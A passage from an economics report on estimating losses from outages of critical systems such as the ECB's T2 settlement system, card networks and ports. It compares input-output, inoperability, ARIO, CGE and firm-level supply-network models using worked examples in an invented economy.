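T2 had a second major incident on 24 November 2025, which delayed the deadline for payments between banks by 90 minutes and the start of the next day's settlement by more than three and a half hours. Two short outages followed in the early hours of 29 June and 6 July 2026, the second lasting about 40 minutes. An ECB spokesperson told Canepa and Khushi (2026) that a software update caused both (*ECB payment system suffers second outage in a week*).

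Some payments were still late when the business day began on 6 July, but a treasurer at a large bank said the problem was soon over. The timing was favourable because T2 settled only 8% of its daily value between 2:30 and 7 a.m. in 2025. The same 40-minute outage just before the evening deadline could have left banks with no time to react.

These events show that an availability target is a poor guide to large losses. T2 was available 99.8% of the time in 2025, beating its 99.7% target despite the February outage. T2 is open for 22½ hours on each of about 255 days a year, so the target would allow roughly 17 hours of downtime a year. A 17-hour outage on one payday would count the same toward the target as 26 outages of 40 minutes at night.

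Past availability can also be a misleading guide to the risk of outages. According to annual figures cited by Reuters, T2 was available at all times in 2021, 2022 and 2023, after a string of outages in 2020. An estimate of outage frequency based only on those three years would have been zero.

A year after the February outage, the ECB was still working out how much its decision to stay open late had helped. It had launched a survey of banks about this, due at the end of February 2026 (ECB, 2026). Kotidis and Schreft's estimate for the American attack gives some reason to expect a benefit, but in that case the settlement system worked all day and only some of its users were down.

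### When shoppers can't pay

Shops usually notice an interbank outage only when wages or payments from the card companies arrive late. When the card network stops, as Interac's did during the Rogers outage, shops lose sales immediately. The size of the loss depends on whether customers can pay another way and whether they come back the next day.

Alvarez, Argente and Van Patten provide some of the best evidence on this question in *On the Resilience of Payment Methods*, although their evidence comes from power cuts and storms. They combined county-level records of US power outages with weather records, individual card and bank transactions, and purchases that households scan at home for market researchers. They also surveyed people in the United States, Spain and Sweden.

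Part of the work is an event study that tracks spending before and after many disasters. Spending rises beforehand as people stock up, largely on credit. It then falls sharply, especially after hurricanes, which tend to cause long power cuts. Digital payments fall and cash payments rise, most of all in places without power.

Alvarez and colleagues find that people turn to cash in a disaster for three reasons: electronic payment stops working, they withdraw extra cash as a precaution, and they then spend that extra cash. The disaster alone does not change how people choose to pay. Nearly half of surveyed consumers could not use their preferred electronic method during an outage. Households and places with more cash completed more purchases, and their spending fell less.

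A hurricane closes shops and roads and spoils food, so payment failures can't explain the whole fall in spending. A cyberattack on a card network leaves the power on and the shops stocked, which would make the loss smaller than after a hurricane. But people withdraw cash and buy extra food before a hurricane, and they don't before a cyberattack, which would make the loss larger.

After Spain's blackout of 28 April 2025, communications in many areas returned two hours later than electricity, according to *The Impact of the 28 April 2025 Blackout on Spain's Payment Systems* (2025), from the country's central bank. During those two hours, a shop could have power but no connection to the banks, much as it would in an attack on a payment system. Backup arrangements limited some of the effects. In *How do we pay when the power goes out?*, also published by the central bank, González Constán (2026)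 says cash kept daily purchases going during the blackout, which lasted almost 24 hours in some places.

People who keep cash at home might have kept up their spending without it, since they may also be more cautious in other ways or live near shops that stay open. To find out, Alvarez and colleagues are running a randomised trial with a panel of households whose purchases the research company NielsenIQ tracks. About half receive official advice on preparing for emergencies, and the researchers follow everyone's purchases through the next hurricane season.

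The advice goes to randomly chosen households, so those that receive it and those that don't should otherwise be alike. The advice has already increased how much cash people want to hold. If the households that received it also keep spending more steadily during outages, the advice must be the reason. It will be harder to show that the cash itself made the difference, because people who take emergency advice seriously may also buy batteries and tinned food.

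Cash matters in a payment outage, but it may not matter for long. Suppose shops in the invented economy sell $100 million of goods a day by card, and the card network stops for a day.

| Case | Customers who can pay in cash | Missed purchases made up later | Value added lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day, little cash | 10% | 80% | $7.2m |
| 1 day, more cash | 40% | 80% | $4.8m |
| 5 days, cash running out | 10% on average | 50% | $90m |

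If people carry more cash, the one-day loss falls by a third. The five-day outage costs nearly nineteen times as much as the one-day outage with more cash, because most people have spent their cash by the second day and don't make up for five missed lunches by buying more the following week. The table includes only the shops' own value added, at 40% of sales, and leaves out their suppliers' losses.

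Cash machines can fail at the same time as card payments, as some did during the Rogers outage. A household that keeps $200 at home therefore has a more reliable fallback than one that plans to withdraw cash during an attack.

### When the records are wrong

In all of these outages, the records of how much each bank held survived. When T2 restarted, it could work through the queue because the central banks knew those balances and which payments were waiting. The damage from an attack that altered those records would be harder to repair, even if every computer kept running.

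Suppose an attacker changes the balances of 1,000 customers at a bank with a million accounts. The bank finds out that some balances are wrong but doesn't know which, so it has to check every account. If 200 employees can each check 50 accounts a day, that takes 100 days. Automatic checks would be much faster if the bank had a copy it could trust, but an intruder who stayed hidden for months may have altered the copies as well. Eisenbach and colleagues cite an estimate that financial firms take more than half a year on average to notice a breach, and backups may not go back that far. The port of Nagoya's, for example, went back three days.

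The T2 outage is a small example of this. Nobody had corrupted the database, but the central banks kept a working second site idle for hours because they suspected the database might contain an error. If they had been right, they could not have switched over until they found the error. A second site protects against equipment failure, but if it copies every change to the database, it also copies any false ones.

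A bank that doubts its own records also has a strong reason to stop sending payments, because Fedwire payments are final. If it sends $10 million to the wrong recipient, it has to ask for the money back or go to court. Other banks may stop paying it too, because they don't know whether its claims on them are real.

Missing payments could become permanent losses. In the one-day simulation, Eisenbach and colleagues compared each impaired bank's missing money with its capital, the cushion that absorbs losses before depositors are at risk. For a bank with a larger shortfall than 95% of the others, the missing money equaled 37% of its main capital. The bank would receive all of that money the day after an ordinary outage, but it might have to write some of it off if the records were beyond repair and the payments ended in dispute.

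Central bank lending helps less when banks have to rebuild their records. A loan can replace the money a bank was expecting, but it can't replace the record of which customers the money belonged to. Eisenbach and colleagues suggest that the authorities might have to close banks for a few days while the banks do this, which would stop payments that the attack had not affected.

A 1985 software failure at the Bank of New York is a partial precedent. It damaged the database the bank used to identify who should receive its payments. Kotidis and Schreft recount that the Federal Reserve kept Fedwire open for the bank until 2:15 the next morning and then made it an unusually large loan. The failure was an accident at one bank, and the bank knew about it the same day. An attacker could try to disrupt several banks at once and hide the damage for longer.

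## Tracing losses between industries with input-output models

The factor m in the loss formula represents how far a port or payment outage spreads to other firms. To estimate it, economists usually start with an input-output table, which records what each industry bought from every other industry in a year. Wassily Leontief turned such tables into a model in the 1930s, and most later methods modify his model.

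### The Leontief model

Divide the invented economy into two industries, transport and "the rest", and leave out imports to keep the arithmetic short. In a normal year, in billions of dollars:

| | To transport | To the rest | To final users | Gross output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales by transport | 2 | 8 | 10 | 20 |
| Sales by the rest | 6 | 64 | 90 | 160 |
| Value added | 12 | 88 | – | – |

Final users are households, governments, investors and foreign buyers. Their purchases, called final demand, total $100 billion. Value added is also $100 billion, since both are measures of GDP.

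Dividing each purchase by the buyer's gross output gives the recipe for a dollar of output. A dollar of transport uses 0.10 of transport and 0.30 of the rest, while a dollar of the rest uses 0.05 of transport and 0.40 of the rest. These four numbers form a matrix A, in which aᵢⱼ is what industry j buys from industry i for each dollar that j produces. Everything an industry makes goes either to industries or to final users, so with x for outputs and f for final demand:

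x = Ax + f, and therefore x = (I − A)⁻¹f

Here I is the identity matrix, the matrix equivalent of the number 1. In the invented economy, (I − A)⁻¹ has a first row of 1.143 and 0.095 and a second row of 0.571 and 1.714. The first column means that one more dollar of final demand for transport requires $1.14 of transport output and $0.57 of output from the rest of the economy. These totals include the inputs, the inputs to those inputs, and so on.

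Suppose an attack reduces transport output by 10% for 10 days. Transport normally sells $548 million in that time, so it loses $55 million of sales. At 60 cents of value added per dollar of sales, its own loss of value added is $33 million.

The model calculates output from final demand, so it cannot directly represent an attack on supply. Modellers instead cut final demand until output falls by the amount lost in the attack. Santos, in *An Input-Output Framework for Assessing Disaster Impacts on Nashville Metropolitan Region*, calls this a "forced" demand reduction and acknowledges it as a limitation. To lower transport output by $55 million, final demand for transport must fall by $55 million / 1.143, or $48 million. Sales in the rest of the economy then fall by 0.571 × $48 million, or $27 million.

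| Loss over 10 days | Transport | The rest | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final demand | $48m | – | $48m |
| Gross output | $55m | $27m | $82m |
| Value added | $33m | $15m | $48m |

Lost GDP equals lost final demand, and in this model it always does. The value added in a dollar of output is one dollar minus the purchased inputs, so adding up value added over all industries means adding up the entries of (I − A)x. For a loss Δx caused by a demand cut Δf:

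lost GDP = sum of (I − A)Δx = sum of (I − A)(I − A)⁻¹Δf = sum of Δf

In plain terms, every dollar a final user pays ends up as someone's value added somewhere along the supply chain.

An output multiplier is therefore not a GDP multiplier. Each dollar of lost final demand for transport reduces gross output by $1.71 but GDP by exactly $1, so quoting the $82 million as the economic loss overstates that loss by 71%. The loss formula should use an m of 48/33, or about 1.46.

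### Which way the losses run

The rest of the economy loses $15 million of value added in this calculation because transport buys less fuel and fewer repairs from it. The calculation assumes that final users absorb the shortage by giving up 17.5% of the transport they normally buy, while firms get all the transport they need for their slightly lower output. It therefore leaves out factories that stop because their parts have not arrived, which is most of the problem when a port or customs platform fails.

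A variant named after the economist A. Ghosh traces losses in the other direction, from suppliers to customers. If a customer receives less of an input, its output falls by roughly the value of what is missing. Transport makes up 5% of costs in the rest of the economy, so a 10% shortage of transport first cuts output there by 0.5%. Firms there then supply less to one another, and the fall reaches 0.83%, or $37 million. The model's weakness is that it counts a missing $50 delivery as about $50 of lost output, even if the delivery contained the only valve for a $10,000 machine.

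Estimating physical dependence separately is one way to reduce that problem. *C-SWIM* (2026), a model of a solar storm that disables satellites, starts from an estimate of how much of each industry's productivity depends on each satellite service, so losing a cheap but vital service can cause a large initial loss. The standard Ghosh calculation then spreads that loss to other industries. The result is lost gross output, which is larger than lost GDP.

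At the opposite extreme, suppose every industry needs transport in fixed proportion to its output and has no stocks. A 10% shortage of transport then cuts all output by 10%, and the ten-day outage costs $274 million of GDP, compared with $48 million in the earlier estimate from the same table. The estimates differ because they make different assumptions about whether a transport shortage stops other production. The table of purchases contains no information about that, but data on individual firms contain some.

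### Inoperability

Risk analysts often prefer to work with percentages. Write the Leontief equation once for a normal year and once for a disrupted one, subtract, and divide each industry's line by its normal output. The result is the inoperability input-output model:

q = A*q + c*, with A*ᵢⱼ = aᵢⱼxⱼ/xᵢ

- qᵢ is industry i's inoperability, the share of its normal output that it cannot produce, from 0 to 1.
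- c*ᵢ is the cut in final demand for industry i, divided by i's normal output.
- A*ᵢⱼ is the share of i's output that normally goes to industry j. If j stops completely, i loses that share of its sales.

In the example, transport sells 40% of its output to the rest of the economy, and the rest sells 3.75% of its output to transport. If demand for transport falls by 8.75% of its output, transport becomes 10% inoperable and the rest becomes 0.625% inoperable. Multiplying these percentages by normal outputs gives the same losses as before, $55 million and $27 million.

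Dietzenbacher and Miller (2015), in *Reflections on the Inoperability Input--Output Model*, argue that the inoperability model is a straightforward application of the standard input-output model, and the derivation supports this. *Return of the inoperability* (2019) describes "unrest" among researchers over the issue and looks for a new role for the concept. The inoperability model is useful in practice because plant managers can estimate a percentage more easily than a change in final demand.

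It is also easier to misread. *Cybersecurity and its cascading effect on societal systems*, by Toregas and Santos, uses a "10% disruption" to the information-technology (IT) sector as the initial shock, and the sector ends up 12.87% inoperable because its customers also cut back. In the invented economy, treating the 10% as the initial shock raises transport's inoperability to 11.4% and the GDP loss from $48 million to $55 million.

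### Recovery over time

The static model has no calendar. The dynamic version adds one:

dq/dt = K(A*q + c* − q)

The bracket is the gap between the inoperability that current demand implies and the industry's actual inoperability. K contains one recovery rate for each industry. A rate of 0.25 a day means the industry starts closing the gap at a quarter of its size per day. When the gap reaches zero, the equation becomes the static model again. The values in K must be positive in this equation, or the damage would grow after the repair, although Santos describes them as negative or zero.

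Once demand is back to normal and other industries are healthy, inoperability shrinks exponentially. To get from q₀ to a lower level q₁ in T days, an industry needs a rate of

k = ln(q₀/q₁) / [T(1 − A*ᵢᵢ)]

If transport goes from 10% inoperable to 1% in ten days, k is 2.303/(10 × 0.9), or 0.26 a day. Recovering at that rate after the ten-day outage adds $14 million to transport's $33 million loss of value added. An estimate that ends when the computers restart would leave out the $14 million.

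The formula also shows that analysts choose K by assuming a recovery time. The equation can trace how a slow industry holds back its suppliers, but it cannot predict how long repairs will take. An analyst who used the South Korean government's first forecast for the burned Daejeon systems would have modelled a one-month recovery, but recovery took 95 days.

### Stocks and bottlenecks

Hallegatte, in *An Adaptive Regional Input-Output Model and its Application to the Assessment*, of Hurricane Katrina's cost, added limits on production and ways for firms to adapt. The model's name is usually shortened to ARIO, and a later version includes stocks. Issa, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A refined adaptive regional input-output model*, set out how it works at each step:

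1. Each industry adds up its orders from other industries, final users, exporters and anyone rebuilding after the disaster.
2. It makes what customers ordered, up to its capacity, unless it is short of an input. If its stock of an input is S and its target stock is Sʳ, it can make only a fraction S/(ψSʳ) of that amount whenever S is below ψSʳ. The parameter ψ, often 0.8, allows for some flexibility.
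3. The scarcest input sets the limit, however plentiful the others are.
4. An industry that cannot fill all its orders gives every customer the same fraction.
5. Firms restock, and industries with too many orders gradually raise their capacity through overtime or extra shifts.

A cyberattack usually destroys no buildings, so the first step includes almost none of the rebuilding orders that normally give a region extra work after an earthquake or a hurricane.

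A simplified version with fixed proportions shows how much stocks can reduce the loss. Suppose firms in the rest of the economy keep one day's worth of the goods that transport brings them. A 10% shortage uses a tenth of a day's supply each day, so the stock lasts all ten days. If firms can also store the goods they can't ship, the loss falls from $274 million to transport's own $33 million.

Now suppose half the firms keep two days' worth of stock and the other half keep none. The average is still one day, but the firms without stock lose 10% of their output throughout, and the total loss is $153 million. Hallegatte's 2012 working paper, *Modeling the roles of heterogeneity, substitution, and inventories*, finds the same effect in a simulation of Hurricane Katrina, where differences between firms within an industry worsen bottlenecks and raise the total loss. Estimates based on industry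 averages can therefore greatly understate a country's risk.

Supplies also differ in how easily firms can stock them. *Modeling the Role of Inventories and Heterogeneity*, a later paper on the same model, distinguishes three kinds. A shortage of electricity or water can paralyse an economy at once because nobody can store enough of either. Steel and chemicals are just as necessary, but stocks delay the effects of a shortage. Other supplies matter only in the long run, and imports can easily replace them. A port outage mostly interrupts goods that firms can store. Payment clearing is closer to electricity, though cash and trade credit provide some of the protection that stocks do.

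Results depend heavily on settings that few modellers can measure. According to Issa and colleagues, earlier tests found that changing only the target stock and the time needed to restock could make the difference between an early loss of value added of under 20% and complete collapse. Several studies of other disasters reused the settings chosen for Hurricane Katrina.

Issa and colleagues tested three versions of the model on the 2016 Kumamoto earthquakes in Japan. The official estimate of indirect losses in the first month was ¥81 billion to ¥113 billion.

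| Version | Loss in first 30 days | Median loss over 5 years |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | ¥101bn | ¥581bn |
| More detailed rebuilding and housing | ¥91bn | ¥257bn |
| The same, with revised settings for firms' behaviour | ¥88bn | ¥102bn |

All three versions fit the first month, so the first month gives no basis for choosing which one to trust over five years. For an outage of days or weeks, this early fit is more relevant and more encouraging. But the modellers already had insurance data on the damage, which they used to set the initial 19% fall in value added, while an analyst estimating the effects of a future cyberattack has to guess that number.

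### Prices and substitution

When transport is scarce, its price rises. Firms then combine loads, send urgent goods first, or buy from nearby suppliers. Computable general equilibrium (CGE) models include these responses. In these models, households buy what they most value within their budgets, firms maximize profit, and prices adjust until supply equals demand in every market.

Such models usually describe a firm's flexibility by its elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma), the percentage change in the ratio of two inputs when their relative price changes by 1%. For a firm that spends 5% of its costs on transport and keeps its other inputs unchanged, a common formula is:

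output = [0.05 × Tʳ + 0.95]^(1/r), with r = (σ − 1)/σ

T is the share of its normal transport that the firm still gets. Setting σ at 0 gives fixed proportions.

| Elasticity (σ) | Output lost if 10% of transport is missing | If 50% is missing | If 90% is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | 3.4% | 11% |
| 0.4 | 0.6% | 5.7% | 46% |
| 0.1 | 0.8% | 31% | 86% |
| 0 | 10% | 50% | 90% |

Even a little flexibility removes most of the loss from a mild shortage, but the loss from a severe one depends heavily on how much flexibility there is. A 100% shortage would cause a total loss in every row of the table. Issa and colleagues cite an estimate of 0.38 to 0.41 for the elasticity after a shock. It is probably lower in the first days of an outage, because firms need time to find another supplier.

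Koks, Carrera and colleagues (2016) explain in *Regional disaster impact analysis* that input-output models have a reputation for overestimating losses because they leave out substitution, while CGE models have a reputation for underestimating losses because they can include more substitution than firms could manage in the short run. They compared two hybrid models, including ARIO, and a CGE model on the same two floods in Italy's Po valley. Estimates of the total loss and its distribution across regions differed by up to a factor of seven, depending on the assumed recovery.

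The other hybrid, MRIA, calculates how regions can meet demand with their remaining capacity. *Assessing the Macroeconomic Impacts of Disasters* (2025), which updates the model, emphasises that undamaged regions can raise production, so the model measures their gains as well as the losses elsewhere. This helps when modelling floods, but it matters less for a national customs outage, which hits every region at once.

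*Operational and Economy-Wide Impacts of Compound Cyberattacks and Extreme Weather Events* (2022), a CGE study of New York's power supply, suggests how large the underestimate could be. In its simulations, neither a heatwave nor a cyberattack alone affected other industries. The two together cost $2 million, and the most disruptive version of the combined event cost $120 million, or 2.7% of the state's daily GDP. These losses came to between $1,054 and $1,078 per megawatt-hour of missing electricity, compared with estimates of $3,405 for New York City's 1977 blackout and $9,300 for the 2003 blackout in the Northeast. The researchers present their figure as a lower bound, and the blackout estimates suggest that the actual cost could be much higher.

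Modellers can also add substitution one measure at a time. *Complex Economic Consequence Analysis to Protect the Maritime Infrastructure* (Egan, Nelson and colleagues, 2022) cites a study of a 90-day disruption at two Texas ports, Beaumont and Port Arthur. Rerouting ships, keeping exports for domestic use, replacing imports and similar measures reduced the modelled loss of regional output by 70%. Much of that reduction would disappear in a customs outage, because rerouting ships would do little good.

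### Estimates for a disrupted IT sector

Two studies from George Washington University apply the inoperability model to a 10% disruption of the American IT sector. Toregas and Santos use 2016 data on 70 sectors and define IT as telecommunications, broadcasting and data processing. Hyatt and Santos, in *An Input-Output Model to Determine the Operability and Economic Impacts of IT*, use data for 2016 to 2020 and add computer systems design to that definition.

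| | Toregas and Santos | Hyatt and Santos |
|---|---|---|
| Loss in the IT sector | $140bn | $173bn (2016) to $217bn (2020) |
| Loss in professional, scientific and technical services | $53bn | $14bn to $17bn (2016–19) |
| Most affected sector outside IT, by inoperability | Management of companies, 6.6% | Film and sound recording, about 3.7% |

The dollar figures are annualised and show the cost of a disruption lasting a whole year. Dividing them by 36.5 gives the cost of a ten-day outage. The figures measure output, not value added.

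The losses that Toregas and Santos list for all 70 sectors add up to about $820 billion, nearly six times the loss in IT itself. This total is hard to reconcile with their equations. Their figures imply that the IT sector sells about $1.1 trillion a year, so the initial 10% shock cuts demand by about $109 billion, and GDP should fall by the same amount. For gross output to fall by $820 billion, value added would have to be only 13% of sales, but it is more than half in the American economy as a whole. The losses in Hyatt and Santos are more plausible, since the ten other sectors that lost most together lost roughly $60 billion a year in 2016 to 2019.

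Hyatt and Santos's results for 2020 also need caution. Professional services drop from first place to 34th, and printing jumps to second with a loss of $17 billion. The researchers attribute these changes to the pandemic, but mislabelled rows are a more likely explanation. Printing's inoperability was below 2% in every year they report, so a $17 billion loss would require the industry to have sales of more than $850 billion.

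### What interviews added

In *Costs to the U.S. Economy of Information Infrastructure Failures* (2006), Dynes, Andrijcic and Johnson used a better source for the first step. They asked managers at a large manufacturer, its suppliers and an oil refinery how production would change hour by hour and day by day if an attack cut their internet connection or disabled a control system. They then scaled each firm's lost production to its share of the regional industry and put the result into an inoperability model.

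| Firm and event | 3 days | 10 days | Indirect loss per dollar of direct loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electrical parts maker, no internet | $0 | $22.6m | $0.76 |
| Car parts maker, no internet | $3.0m | $65.2m | $0.66 |
| Oil refiner, no internet | $0 | $0 | – |
| Oil refiner, safety system disabled | $96.8m | $404.8m | $0.44 |

For the car parts maker, an outage about three times as long costs 22 times as much. According to the interviews, this is because the firm kept three to five days of stock and its suppliers prepared nothing for collection without an electronic instruction. But the electrical parts maker's suppliers knew its forecasts and would probably have kept delivering without being told, and the refiner could take orders by telephone.

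The last column corresponds to values of m between 1.44 and 1.76, close to the 1.46 in the invented economy. Those ratios come from the input-output table and stay the same whether an outage lasts an hour or a month. The managers supplied everything in the results that depends on time.

Dynes and colleagues assumed that no one else would supply the missing goods and that firms would not work above normal levels afterwards, so their estimates of dollar losses may be too high. But in 2006 many of the suppliers could fall back on telephone and fax, and firms that have since dropped those routines would run into trouble sooner.

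### Three methods for the same blackouts

Sprintson and Oughton (2025), in *Assessing the Sensitivities of Input-Output Methods for Natural Hazard-Induced Power Outage*, show how much depends on the choice of model. They studied the blackouts after Hurricane Ian in 2022 and Tropical Storm Isaias in 2020, and the Texas blackouts of February 2021. For each one they measured the initial shock from household interruptions, from missing kilowatt-hours and from the dimming of lights in satellite images. They then put each measure into three models:

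- The inoperability model, which traces losses back to suppliers.
- A combination of the Leontief and Ghosh models, which traces them to suppliers and customers.
- A "critical input" model, in which a given percentage cut in electricity cuts every industry by the same percentage.

The results for indirect losses within the United States from the Texas blackouts were:

| Measure of the shock | Initial shock | Inoperability | Leontief and Ghosh | Critical input |
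|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household interruptions | $67m | $45m | $118m | $5.8bn |
| Missing kilowatt-hours | $192m | $130m | $340m | $16.8bn |
| Satellite images | $148m | $100m | $262m | $13.0bn |

The highest estimate is about 130 times the lowest for the same missing kilowatt-hours, and about 370 times the lowest across the whole table.

The pattern arises because the inoperability model always multiplies the shock by about 0.68, the combined model by 1.8 and the critical input model by 88. These ratios hold for both Ian and Isaias. Most of the 88 comes from assuming that all final purchases fall by the same percentage. Final purchases of electricity, gas and water are 1.78% of GDP in the data, so this assumption multiplies the shock by about 56 before any loss spreads between industries.

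Averaging such results does not help. The mean for Texas, $4.18 billion, falls between the two groups of estimates and is not close to any of them.

Outside evidence cannot settle the matter either. An earlier inoperability study put the indirect cost in Texas at $664 million, about five times the $130 million from the inoperability model among these three. The critical input results are closer to an official estimate of up to $27.2 billion, but such storm totals usually include property damage, which none of the three models covers.

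Sprintson and Oughton treat their dollar figures as upper bounds because the models leave out backup generators, substitution and production made up later. That is reasonable for the critical input model, but the other two models also leave out the production that stops for lack of power, so their estimates could be too low.

### What the models can rank

Sprintson and Oughton advise analysts to rely more on the ranking of industries by loss than on the dollar totals. This is sound within a single linear model, because doubling the shock doubles every industry's loss and leaves the order unchanged. A government could use the ranking to decide which suppliers to ask first about their cash reserves, even without knowing how large an attack would be.

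Rankings are less stable across models. In Texas, finance and business services lost most in both the combined and the critical input models. Mining and mineral products came next in the combined model, but education and health came next in the critical input model, followed by construction. The two IT studies agree even less. Toregas and Santos's top ten sectors for inoperability include nine outside IT, and only three of those nine are in Hyatt and Santos's top ten.

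Industries also rank differently depending on whether losses are measured as a share of output or in dollars. In Toregas and Santos, waste management ranks fourth by share of output lost but 31st by dollar loss, at $6 billion.

A ranking by sales can also miss the users who most need a system. Toregas and Santos place hospitals 55th of 70 industries, with 1.39% inoperability, because hospitals sell little to the IT sector or its suppliers. On the day of the CrowdStrike update, researchers found disruptions at about a third of the American hospitals they checked.

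Single-point systems are hard to represent in input-output tables because the tables have rows for industries, and a customs platform or a settlement system is not an industry. Before running the model, an analyst has to decide how much each industry would lose without the system, and that decision largely determines the result.

The other difficulty is that the forced-demand method works only for partial failures, and such systems can fail completely. In the invented economy, if final users gave up transport entirely, transport output would fall by only 57%, because other industries would still buy it. To model a larger fall, the modeller has to cut final demand for everything else as well. For a 100% fall, the ten-day loss is the whole $2.7 billion of GDP, and m rises to 8.3, from 1.46 for the 10% outage. A multiplier estimated from small disruptions therefore cannot predict the loss when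 transport stops altogether. That loss depends on how long stocks last and which firms can move their goods another way.

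## Firm-level supply networks and missing inputs

An input-output table can show how much refrigerator makers as a group spend on electrical parts, but not that one factory buys all its compressors from a single supplier. If that supplier stops, the factory stops too, even if the electrical parts industry as a whole loses only 1% of its output.

Diem, Borsos and colleagues (2021), in *Quantifying firm-level economic systemic risk from nation-wide supply networks*, used records of which firms in Hungary sell to which others to test how much it matters which firms in an industry lose output. They reduced the output of the electronic components industry by 18% in three ways: by cutting all 69 firms equally, by stopping one firm completely, and by cutting a different firm by 59%. An industry table can't distinguish these cases, but the damage to other industries differed greatly between them.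 Firms in the same industry can have very different trading partners. Two of these component makers picked at random have a 56% chance of sharing no type of supplier and an 85% chance of sharing no type of customer.

### Hulten's theorem and its limits

If sales were a good guide to a supplier's importance, nobody would need to map these connections. Hulten's theorem, from 1978, says that they are, under certain conditions:

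% change in GDP ≈ (supplier's sales ÷ GDP) × % change in supplier's productivity

If a supplier's sales equal 4% of GDP and it becomes 1% less productive, meaning it makes 1% less from the same inputs, GDP falls by about 0.04%. This is because firms in a competitive market buy an input until one more unit is worth only its price, so losing a few units costs the economy about what they sold for.

The theorem holds for small shocks. *The Macroeconomic Impact of Microeconomic Shocks* (Baqaee and Farhi, 2019) points out that Walmart and American electricity producers each have sales of roughly 4% of US GDP, so the theorem treats them as equally important. But if Walmart closed, most shoppers could go to another shop, while few firms could operate without electricity.

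When an input that is hard to replace becomes scarce, its price rises and its sales make up a larger share of GDP, so each further loss does more damage than the last. A better approximation of the damage uses the average of the input's shares before and after the shock. *How Microeconomic Disruptions Affect the Macroeconomy* (Baqaee, 2025) reports that oil sales rose from 2% of world GDP in 1972 to almost 8% in 1980. Allowing for this increase raises the estimated damage from the 1970s oil shocks from 0.23% of world output to 0.61%.

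The theorem usually overstates the loss from a shock to an ordinary firm with many competitors, because the firm's customers move to rivals. Baqaee and Farhi therefore expect substitution to soften shocks to single firms and a lack of substitutes to worsen shocks to whole industries. A single-point national system is one organisation, but it has no rivals, so its failure is more like the failure of an industry.

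Suppose the customs platform in the invented economy charges $40 million a year in fees, or 0.04% of GDP. If it stops for five days, the theorem puts the loss at five days' fees, about $0.55 million. The earlier worked example put the loss at $24 million, 44 times as much. The shock is far too large for the theorem because the whole service disappears. The fee is also set by the government rather than the market, and an importer with a container of ripe grapes would pay much more to get it released. Because the fee doesn't rise during the outage, spending on customs clearance doesn't reflect its scarcity the way spending on oil did.

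Payments have the same problem and are close to the fixed-proportions case in the input-output models. A shop may spend 1% of its revenue on card fees but lose most of a day's sales if it can't take card payments.

There is also evidence that losing suppliers raises firms' costs more than the theorem's assumptions imply. Baqaee reports that Belgian manufacturers' unit costs rise by around 0.3% for each 1% of suppliers that disappear, whereas under perfect competition they would not rise at all. This evidence comes from permanent losses, however, and a short outage could have a smaller or larger effect.

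### The Economic Systemic Risk Index

Diem and colleagues' index, the ESRI, estimates the share of a country's output that would be lost if a given firm stopped operating and nobody replaced it. The researchers built a network of 91,595 Hungarian firms for 2017 from value added tax records, which show who sells to whom and for how much. They kept only links with at least two transactions.

The index treats a firm's inputs as either essential or non-essential. Rubber is essential to a tyre maker, so with 60% of its usual rubber it can make at most 60% of its usual tyres. Consultants are non-essential, at least in the short run. If the tyre maker could keep production at 80% without any non-essential inputs, losing 40% of them would cost it 8% of production. With output and inputs measured as shares of their normal levels, the rule is:

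output = the smaller of
(a) the share left of the scarcest essential input
(b) β + (1 − β) × the share left of the non-essential inputs

Here β is what the firm can produce without any non-essential inputs, or 0.8 for the tyre maker. The calculation then runs as follows:

1. Set one firm's output to zero.
2. Work downstream. Apply the rule to the firm's customers, then to their customers. The loss is smaller if the stopped firm had a low market share, because the index assumes that such firms are easier to replace.
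3. Work upstream separately. Each supplier loses its sales to the stopped firm and buys less from its own suppliers.
4. Repeat until nothing changes, and give each firm the larger of its upstream and downstream losses.
5. Weight each firm's loss by its share of total sales and add up the results.

Diem and colleagues found that 32 firms each had a score of about 23%. Only 165 firms scored above 1%, and the median was 0.00017%. The top 32 accounted for 45% of the sum of all scores, so if one firm fails at random, nearly half of the expected loss comes from the small chance that it is one of them. The sum itself is not a possible loss, since 32 times 23% is more than seven times the economy.

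The 32 firms have almost the same score because they depend on one another. About two-thirds form a core in which the failure of one stops the others, and the remaining third supply that core. Some of these suppliers are tiny, and their sales don't indicate how much damage their failure would cause. For example, if a firm with $1 million of annual sales makes a seal that a factory with $200 million of annual sales can't get elsewhere, the firm's failure would stop at least $201 million of annual sales, including its own.

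The group also changes quickly. Only 20 of the 32 firms at the top in 2016 were still there in 2017, so a government using the index to decide which firms to protect would have to update its list every year.

The 23% measures sales and is not a forecast of lost GDP. The calculation doesn't include time, so it gives the same result for a two-day stoppage and a permanent closure. The index also leaves out stocks, imports and exports. The scores depend heavily on which inputs are treated as essential. If every input is, 66 firms score about 42%, but if none is, no group of firms has extreme scores.

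The index has a more serious problem for single-point systems, because its main version treats goods as essential to manufacturers but treats all services as non-essential, including transport, telecommunications, banking and public administration. A port operator or payment network would therefore get a low score because of this assumption, not because data showed that firms could operate without it.

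*Estimating the loss of economic predictability from aggregating firm-level production networks* (2023) instead uses a survey of experts on which inputs are essential to 56 industries, and *Systemic risk mitigation in supply chains through network rewiring* (2025) also relies on a survey. Surveys are an improvement, but an industry-level survey can still miss a customs platform that is only a small part of public administration.

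### Reconstructing networks without firm data

Few countries have records like Hungary's, and those that do rarely publish them. *Reconstructing Large-Scale Production Networks* (Bhattathiripad and Veetil, 2026) therefore builds artificial networks from public input-output tables and public counts of firms by size and industry. The method first links firms at random, with links more likely between large firms and between industries that trade a lot with each other. It then spreads each firm's purchases across its suppliers as evenly as the official totals allow. The American network has 6.46 million firms and 340 million links.

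Researchers have already mapped much of Japan's real supply network, so the reconstruction can be checked against it. The reconstruction roughly matched how unevenly customers are spread across firms, but it had far too few pairs of firms that buy from each other (0.03% of links, compared with about 4.6% in the real network). Its firms are also simulated, so it can suggest how concentrated a country's risk is but can't identify which real supplier is critical.

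Bhattathiripad and Veetil then stopped individual firms in these networks under two assumptions about substitution. In the flexible version, a random 1% of links are essential, and firms can partly make up for losing even those. In the rigid version, any supplier that receives at least 5% of a buyer's spending is essential, and the buyer stops if that supplier does. The table gives the average share of national output lost when one of the most damaging 0.1% of firms fails.

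| Country | Flexible | Rigid |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 0.09% | 1.3% |
| United Kingdom | 0.25% | 18% |
| Japan | 0.16% | 48% |
| Australia | 0.30% | 98% |

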